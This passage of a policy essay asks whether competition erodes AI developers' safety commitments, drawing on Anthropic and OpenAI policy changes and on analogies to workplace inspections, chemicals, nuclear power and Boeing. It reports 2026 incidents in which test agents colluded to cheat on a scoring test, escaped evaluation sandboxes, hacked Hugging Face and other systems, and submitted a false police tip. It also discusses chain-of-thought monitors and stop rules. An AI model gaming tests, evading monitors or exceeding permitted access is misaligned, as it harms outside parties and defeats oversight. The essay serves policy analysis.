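Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic relaxed the policy because it expected to fall behind, before any pause had put it at a disadvantage.

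Anthropic replaced the old commitment with three that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until it matches them. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

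These commitments resemble the strategy of staying careful as long as the other player does, and they depend on the same information. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether a commitment applies. The two promises to delay also cover only models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or could plausibly help double the pace of AI progress.

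Williams and Freund initially disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking a promise to pause would have caused much more outcry than publishing a report that admits the risk is high. Other companies might also copy the weaker commitments without copying the new risk reports. They argue that if Anthropic thinks only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for regulation.

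On the other side, the old policy discouraged Anthropic from honestly declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund also doubt that the company would ever have paused, and they note that it kept all its existing safeguards. It gave up a commitment to future security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its models. That level of security is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

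Some people had understood the promise to pause as binding. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company. If Anthropic's staff believed this, outsiders could hardly have known that the pledge was conditional.

Anthropic's later revisions have both strengthened and weakened its internal safeguards. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead.

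In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision saying it "may adjust" its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) lists the conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Critics objected to the provision when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), but these conditions make it narrower than its opening words suggest. Its weak point is that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leaders, so the people a delay would hurt also judge whether a rival's behaviour excuses them from it.

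The same revision responded to the pace of development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company was improving its models more often and had built automated tests to keep up, alongside deeper examinations by experts. Automated tests can cover more versions of a model, so this may have improved safety. But a developer that needs faster tests may also favor dangers that are easy to test for. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI for also no longer treating unknown dangers as a separate category and planning to revise the framework once such dangers became known.

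These revisions are good evidence that competition affects what developers are willing to promise, because both companies name their rivals as the reason. They are weaker evidence about safeguards already in use, since neither company appears to have announced that it removed a working safeguard because of a competitor.

### Have developers kept their voluntary promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that developers first made in 2023. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

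These scores, like those for internal audit, cover only what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose details of its security. The study also did not test whether companies under more competitive pressure kept fewer promises.

Deadlines are easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Williams and Freund count only 12 companies with such frameworks by March 2026, which would make at least four of the 16 more than a year late.

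The trade-off is clearer with computing power, because a developer can use the same chips for safety research or for its next product. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Only OpenAI's own managers could enforce that promise. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

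Voluntary programmes have a much longer record in chemicals and nuclear power, where the results differed sharply between the two industries.

### Who was warned before the Hugging Face break-in?

Events before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face show how OpenAI weighed safety warnings against a deadline. Two employees had warned top executives by email months earlier, according to a New York Times report in Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe several later warnings.

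| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the break-in | Two employees thought the newest models needed better monitoring during tests | Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that models could come out on time |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages, and agents using the internet, without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not learn of the messages or grasp their importance |
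| June 27 | A security tool detected suspicious activity | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| July 5 | Security staff opened an incident after agents caused an outage | They repaired the affected system, and the evaluations resumed |
| July 19 | A security alert led staff to the agents' activity | They began stopping the evaluations |

The executives' reply to the two employees is the most direct evidence that commercial pressure weakened a safeguard. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures after their warning. However, this part of the story depends on two unnamed people, and the emails may not have concerned the tests that later went wrong. The executives also mentioned a release date, which a company might want to meet even without rivals. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes every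 safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

OpenAI's own investigation supports the employees' general concern. The company already used automated monitors to read models' chains of thought on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether cost or haste explains the gap, or whether the company simply overlooked it.

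The handling of the warnings from May to July looks more like a failure of communication. One group had seen the agents misbehave, and another group, responding to an outage weeks later, did not know about it. An internal auditor who checked how the company passed on warnings might have found this weakness, and OpenAI could have fixed it without giving up much to its rivals. But the executives who had read the employees' emails already had the relevant warning, and they might have given an auditor's report the same answer.

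### Who could have stopped the tests?

On-call staff considered stopping the evaluation in June, so they apparently had that authority. Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security. A president is also responsible for releasing products, which makes it harder for Brockman to act as an independent check on the schedule.

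After the break-in, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a substantial improvement, because in June on-call staff could let the tests continue without proving that the activity was harmless.

The harm fell largely on other companies. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, though OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

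Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked them to provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence and release details that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. He had no say in whether OpenAI ran the tests, and only a court could force the company to pay for the damage. California's lawsuit and a private class action may eventually give OpenAI a stronger reason to consider outsiders before it runs tests.

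### Who investigated?

OpenAI investigated itself, with help from outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike. It says its staff found on July 20 that the agents were connected to the attack on Hugging Face, which it then notified. California's attorney general says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Either way, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion on July 16, while the evaluations were still running.

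Separately, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including raw chains of thought, according to beSpacific's repost of METR's account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had cooperated to cheat on a test and that 700 of them had joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the test was scored.

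According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agreement with OpenAI excluded three questions: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13, which left out the early signs in May and June and the last six days before OpenAI began stopping the evaluations. They were not paid and did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

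The investigation gave outsiders independent evidence about the models, and METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it marked, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the investigation did not cover why people at OpenAI let the tests continue after several warnings, which is the question most relevant to competition. The public has learned about those decisions mainly from OpenAI, employees who spoke to a newspaper, and California's allegations.

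METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers carry out or review investigations of the most serious ones, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* went further, blaming OpenAI for the restrictive terms and calling for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, imposed by law if companies would not grant it. This arrangement seems better for severe incidents, because a developer that sets an investigation's scope can leave out its managers' decisions.

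### Anthropic's incidents and a two-month delay

Anthropic's safeguards also failed during cybersecurity tests, in which some of its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic disclosed this on July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role at Hugging Face. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

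In a wider search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic found four models that had reached the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner built the tests in all four cases. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

No public evidence shows that employees warned Anthropic's managers about these tests, or that managers rushed the tests because of a competitor. The immediate problem was that nobody noticed in time to intervene. Anthropic has since built an automated system that blocks an attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

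On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed further cases. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal.

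The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Two months is more than half the usual interval between major models, so a developer that finds a problem this slowly could release its next model before understanding what the last one did.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, ran its own investigation. It searched an enormous number of records and published embarrassing results, which a company concerned only with beating its rivals might have avoided. But after July, customers, journalists and officials were asking every developer about such incidents, so the search may not have been entirely voluntary.

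### Developers sometimes hold models back

Competition does not always override caution, since several developers have delayed strong models. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it then, partly because it feared starting a race, as TIME reported in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (2024). Unusually, no regulator or public scandal had forced the delay. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took a large lead with the public, as the two-developer game predicts when a careful company has a less cautious rival. The race started despite Anthropic's delay.

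In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. This gave defenders time to repair software before attackers had a similar tool. The restriction also reduced Anthropic's sales, though by less than withholding the model entirely would have, because the selected organisations could still use it.

OpenAI slowed its own development after the Hugging Face break-in. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it described "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It also delayed its Astra model and later said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra at all, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026). By December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it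 had lost some time and one version but was still competing.

In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders immediately, but it slows the company down and makes the tests less useful for safety, because evaluators learn less about how a model will behave when customers let it browse real websites.

These cases count against the strongest version of the argument, that competition makes internal restraint impossible. But the largest pauses came after an accident, when state attorneys general were asking OpenAI to preserve documents and customers had reasons to worry. In the game, this raises the expected penalty for cutting corners. Months earlier, when the company faced no such pressure, the two employees had asked for better monitoring, and the executives had chosen to move quickly instead.

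### What Anthropic's growth can show

Anthropic is the usual counterexample to the claim that safety work makes a company less competitive. It has built its reputation on safety, and its safety work did not prevent its quarterly revenue from growing about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

It is harder to show that safety caused any of that growth. Customers may have chosen Claude because it writes good code. In the same year, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause, so someone could just as easily credit the growth to looser rules. Growth might even have led to more safety work, since a company with more revenue can afford more safety researchers.

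The same figures are consistent with the incidents having driven customers away, though they do not show it. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47% in the quarter when Anthropic disclosed its first incidents, but very fast growth usually slows, and Anthropic was also short of computing power.

Even if safety work is profitable overall, the last two weeks of testing before a release might not be. Customers can notice a model that often leaks their data, but they are much less likely to notice that a developer skipped a test for a rare catastrophe. Competition could therefore strengthen the safeguards that customers value while weakening those that mainly protect other people.

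A better test would use data on individual customers. If those who left OpenAI after July mostly chose developers with stronger safeguards, or if banks paid more for a model with an independent audit, that would be evidence that safety work helps developers commercially. No leading developer appears to have published figures on either.

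## What other industries show about inside and outside checks

AI developers have published too little for anyone to measure how a check changes their behaviour or sales. Researchers and official investigators have had decades to study these effects in older industries. They have looked at government inspections of dangerous workplaces, a chemical industry programme with no penalties, a nuclear industry body backed by an insurer and a regulator, and an aircraft maker that did much of its regulator's work.

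### Random inspections in California

The effect of safety inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit after an accident. A workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, with or without an inspection. From 1996 to 2006, however, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection.

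*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions. It counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that firms must keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and tell firms to record more, so logged injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace has not become more dangerous.

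Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effects on growth were also too small to distinguish from zero.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
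|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

Judging by the first two rows, a large loss of jobs or pay is unlikely. The sales figures are much less reassuring because they are compatible with an 8% fall, which many firms would consider serious.

In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) estimated that one inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Only about $33,000 of this was a direct saving on compensation claims. The rest came from avoiding indirect costs such as lost production, which he estimated from an insurer's survey of executives.

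The U.S. Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence "moderate". The inspection agency had chosen firms by lottery, but the researchers did not have the full lottery list, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves. Some of those could have been firms that the agency chose but its inspectors decided not to visit.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme for which they did have the lists. Each local office stated how many workplaces it could inspect, and software drew that number at random from a list of workplaces with high injury rates. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports results for 13,251 workplaces. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this large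 about 7% of the time, so the evidence falls just short of the usual standard. The study found no significant effect on the workplaces' sales, employment or survival.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a larger estimate, that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. Part of the difference probably comes from how the study treated workplaces where inspections did not follow the lottery. After four years, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces but also 28% of those not chosen, according to the researchers' appendix. The researchers had also planned to analyse business outcomes, but left them out of the published paper.

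Both studies measured the effects of inspections. They did not measure the cost of the safety rules themselves, because the firms in both groups had to follow the same rules.

### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks work in much the same way.

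Companies did not need outside verification of their assessments, and one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the results, the association had not expelled any company for poor performance.

King and Lenox used the toxic emissions data that American plants must report to the government, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and product. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

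The members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. The gap in pace was small, at about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' annual improvement. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but few firms joined or left the programme, so that comparison had little data. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before.

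These results are hard to interpret because companies chose whether to join. In a working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that a firm might join because it was struggling to cut pollution, which would make the programme look worse than it was, or because it was going to cut pollution anyway, which would make it look better. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), tried to correct for this using factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not directly affect how much a particular plant pollutes. Across 3,278 plants, it found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year at the time, so the increase offset almost four years of reductions.

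However, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimate in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that membership of Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A simpler method, which compares members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, gives only 0.66. Both methods suggest that the programme helped, but the size of the estimated benefit depends heavily on the statistical correction, because members' plants had more accidents than other plants before any adjustment.

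In a presentation of *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a plausible reason for the difference. Accidents are expensive for a company, and managers can prevent some cheaply by focusing more on safety. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and a company may gain little from it, especially when the law doesn't limit the chemical. A programme without penalties seems to have helped companies do what was already in their interest.

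Responsible Care did help the industry's share prices. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied how an accident at one chemical company affected the shares of others in the same line of business. The average accident reduced those companies' market value by about 0.3% before Bhopal, 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and a negligible amount afterwards. The benefit appeared mainly when the company that had the accident was a member. Investors may have been right to expect fewer accidents from members, but the programme reassured them while its members were cutting pollution no faster than other companies.

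In 2005 the association began to require outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. In preliminary work on pollution, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that members' plants had lower emissions relative to others after certification began, but found no change in the rate at which members' emissions were falling. Outside certification therefore did not clearly help here, whereas changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked made a large difference in Gujarat.

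### A nuclear industry body with force behind it

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 threatened every American company that owned a reactor. The industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year on the recommendation of a panel President Carter had set up, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO's founding chairman said each plant owner was now hostage to every other.

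The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects its members' plants. Around 2010, it visited each of 66 sites every two years for five or six weeks, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. It rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5, and its president has presented the ratings to the companies' chief executives at a closed annual meeting. An executive whose plant does badly faces peers who know that an accident there could close their own plants.

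Plants face financial and legal pressure as well as embarrassment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how INPO's inspections affect the premiums that plants pay to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the industry owns collectively. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up both embarrassment and insurance with its power to revoke a plant's licence. An NRC document makes clear that the commission keeps its legal duty to oversee the plants, whatever INPO does. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

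INPO has also helped remove managers. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO sharply criticised the owner's restart plan, and the company's chairman and president both left in 1988.

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. INPO's chief executive told the presidential commission on the oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. These improvements also helped the business, because a reactor running at 88% of capacity sells over 50% more electricity than one running at 56%.

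It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Nearly every company joined at once, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC became much stricter after the same accident. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), the trade association NEI credits INPO along with the companies' own safety culture, a strong regulator and that regulator's shift in focus towards the largest risks.

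Competition also contributed. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets, and companies sold about half of the country's reactors to new owners who had to compete on price. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) attributes a 10% improvement in operating performance to these changes. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety at these plants did not get worse and may have improved on some measures. This is good evidence that competition doesn't always weaken safeguards, at least where industry and government inspections continue.

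Even this system has missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the pressurised water. The damage had gone on for years despite visits from INPO and the constant presence of NRC inspectors. The NRC's inspector general later found that the commission had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection partly to spare its owner the cost.

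### How Boeing certified much of its own aircraft

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe, but Boeing's employees did much of the work. American law lets the FAA delegate certification tasks to a manufacturer's engineers, who are supposed to represent the agency while doing this work. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification unit, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing at first, and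 79 of 91 by November 2016.

The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) and the inspector general's reports describe how information about MCAS failed to reach the people who needed it.

| Date | What happened | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic | Boeing did not tell the agency, although some of the employees who represented the FAA knew |
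| March 2016 | Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds | Some FAA flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers did not |
| March 2016 | Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | The FAA agreed, without a full understanding of the change |
| December 2018 | After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix | The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software |

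Boeing was under strong commercial pressure to catch up with a more efficient Airbus model, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

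In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, similarly found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing had assessed it properly. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's certification staff.

There is still a serious case for delegation. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The United States had delegated some of this work for decades while flying became much safer, and a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in 2020 that the overall system was sound. No one can know whether the FAA would have caught the flaw by doing everything itself, and its own engineers might have missed it too if Boeing had told them as little.

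The events in the fourth row of the table are harder to blame on delegation. By December 2018 the FAA had the evidence and the legal power to ground the aircraft, but it did not do so until after the second crash. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more say over who represents it inside a manufacturer and created penalties for companies that interfere with those employees.

The failure also badly hurt Boeing's competitiveness. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing reported its first annual loss in over two decades and expected the crisis to cost more than $18 billion, far more than a slower certification would have cost.

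### Which conclusions survive in AI?

Writers on AI policy often draw on industries like these. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who study domestic safety rules are generally optimistic about adapting proven frameworks from nuclear power. More caution is warranted, because AI has no agreed measure of danger, whereas researchers in other industries can count injuries, emissions and emergency shutdowns. Boeing and the FAA took five years to certify the MAX, and an AI developer would release about 17 major models in that time at the usual pace. A factory inspector also knows what an unguarded machine can do, while AI developers are still discovering what their models can do.

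The Californian result should hold for the parts of AI safety that resemble factory safety, such as whether a test environment has an open internet connection and whether monitors are running. Random visits from an inspector who can issue fines would probably improve both. There is less reason to expect the same improvement in tests for dangerous capabilities.

The finding of no detectable harm to business applies less well to AI developers. The Californian firms had 34 employees on average, and inspections did not delay their products. An AI developer that had to wait two weeks for an inspector before each release could lose far more than a workshop that had to repair a guard rail. Inspections that did not delay releases would be closer to those Levine and colleagues studied.

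The choice of data also matters for AI. If reported incidents rose after inspectors visited developers, the cause might be better logs rather than worse safety. Measuring the effect of an AI law requires a data source that the law does not change, such as reports from outside companies whose systems the models damage. No such source yet covers the whole industry.

Of the four cases, Responsible Care probably applies best to AI, because its weakness came from incentives rather than from anything specific to the chemical industry. Members set their own targets, faced no penalty for missing them, and seem to have improved where it was profitable. Voluntary AI frameworks will probably follow the same pattern and protect customers better than other people. AI also has no equivalent of the public emissions register that let King and Lenox discover the problem, so a similar failure among AI developers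 could go on for years without outsiders being able to show it.

INPO is a more hopeful example, but its success depended on conditions that AI mostly lacks. When INPO was set up, electricity companies were largely regional monopolies, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. The Oil & Gas Journal noted that oil companies would worry more about antitrust law and their trade secrets, and AI developers have the same worries. Inspections every two years would also miss most AI models.

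Still, there are only a few frontier developers, and an accident at one can bring regulation on them all, as Three Mile Island did for reactor owners. An AI version of INPO could work if it had a regulator like the NRC behind it, but the United States has no such regulator for AI today. Insurance could supply some of the pressure a regulator would, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers. But insurers need enough claims to set sensible prices, and they have almost none for catastrophic risks.

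Industry bodies can also struggle to reach new entrants. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an interview published by the American Nuclear Society, INPO acknowledges that it has had little communication with some new reactor companies, many of which are developing very small reactors. INPO has existed since 1979, and everyone in its industry needs a licence. An AI body would find it much harder to reach a start-up or a foreign developer whose models anyone can download.

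The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill says in the *Safety is not proprietary* chapter of its report that reform of an industry's own safety culture must accompany government oversight. The contrast between INPO and Responsible Care supports this, although two industries are too few to prove it. King and Lenox suggest that industry programmes may need penalties from well-informed outsiders.

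Delegation to Boeing failed when the regulator lost track of what the company was changing, even though aviation had slow product cycles, well-understood hazards and a regulator with the power to ground aircraft. That lesson applies more strongly to AI, where a model can change much faster than MCAS did. A developer might test one version for a regulator, then train it further or give it new tools before release, as Boeing strengthened MCAS after the FAA had formed its view of the system.

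Governments will have to rely on AI developers' staff for much of the testing, because few officials could do it. The Boeing 737 MAX case shows that governments would still need prompt notice of any change that could make an earlier test misleading, and enough experts of their own to understand the change. Employees who test on the government's behalf would also need a way to report pressure without going through the managers responsible for the release date.

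## Do outside rules make AI developers less competitive?

If regulators need prompt notice of every important change to a model, developers have to spend time giving it. Many politicians and companies argue that such demands make developers less competitive. Their argument assumes that outside rules add cost or delay, that the burden is large enough to affect how well a developer does, and that its rivals escape the burden. The last assumption is easy to overlook. In the two-developer game, a rule that bound both developers left each better off.

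The rivals could be smaller, larger or foreign, and each would gain for a different reason.

| Rival | Why it might gain | What could limit the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller company | The law exempts it | It loses the exemption as it grows |
| Larger company | It spreads the fixed costs of compliance over more revenue | Lighter duties for small companies |
| Foreign company | The law does not reach it, and its own government demands less | Applying the law to everyone who sells in the market |

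Lawmakers cannot easily deal with all three at once. California's revenue threshold protects small developers by sparing them the heavier duties. But a developer just above the threshold has to compete both with smaller companies that are exempt from those duties and with much larger companies that can easily afford to comply.

### The case for concern

US Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". OpenAI has warned that AI development will move to countries with less oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects these and similar statements to argue against them.

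The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the case in more detail in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*. Its main example is the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the Act, a year's work for 355 engineers. The Act covers five American companies and only one Chinese service. American companies have also paid 83% of all fines under the EU's data protection law. ITIF argues that Chinese developers carry no comparable burden at home and are expanding abroad. Language models from Chinese developers rose from 3% to 13% of the world market in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

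At an assumed $300 an hour, Meta's hours would cost $177 million, or only about 0.1% of its 2024 revenue. ITIF could fairly reply that the bigger loss is whatever those engineers would otherwise have built, which is harder to price.

The other figures are weaker evidence. A company pays a fine for breaking a law, so fines do not measure what it costs to obey one. And ITIF notes that the Chinese models gained most in developing countries, where the Digital Markets Act does not apply. DeepSeek's low prices are a simpler explanation for those gains than the possibility that European rules slowed the American companies' work in general.

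### Abiri's reply

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that opponents of regulation assume that a technological lead will last, that safety rules slow developers a great deal, and that moving faster makes a country more secure.

Abiri's evidence on China challenges the idea that foreign rivals escape regulation. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before a company releases a model to the public. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. He reports that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once companies had standard paperwork to submit, and 346 AI services had registered by March 2025.

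Chinese developers face regulation, though it differs from what Western lawmakers are considering. China's 2023 rules apply to services for the public and mostly govern what a chatbot may say. A Chinese developer can train a powerful model and use it in-house without passing the review these rules require.

Abiri points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He concludes that a country should not give up lasting safeguards for a lead that disappears so quickly. However, a delay also uses up a larger share of a short lead. A 30-day delay uses up a sixth of American developers' lead if they are six months ahead, but less than a twentieth if they are two years ahead.

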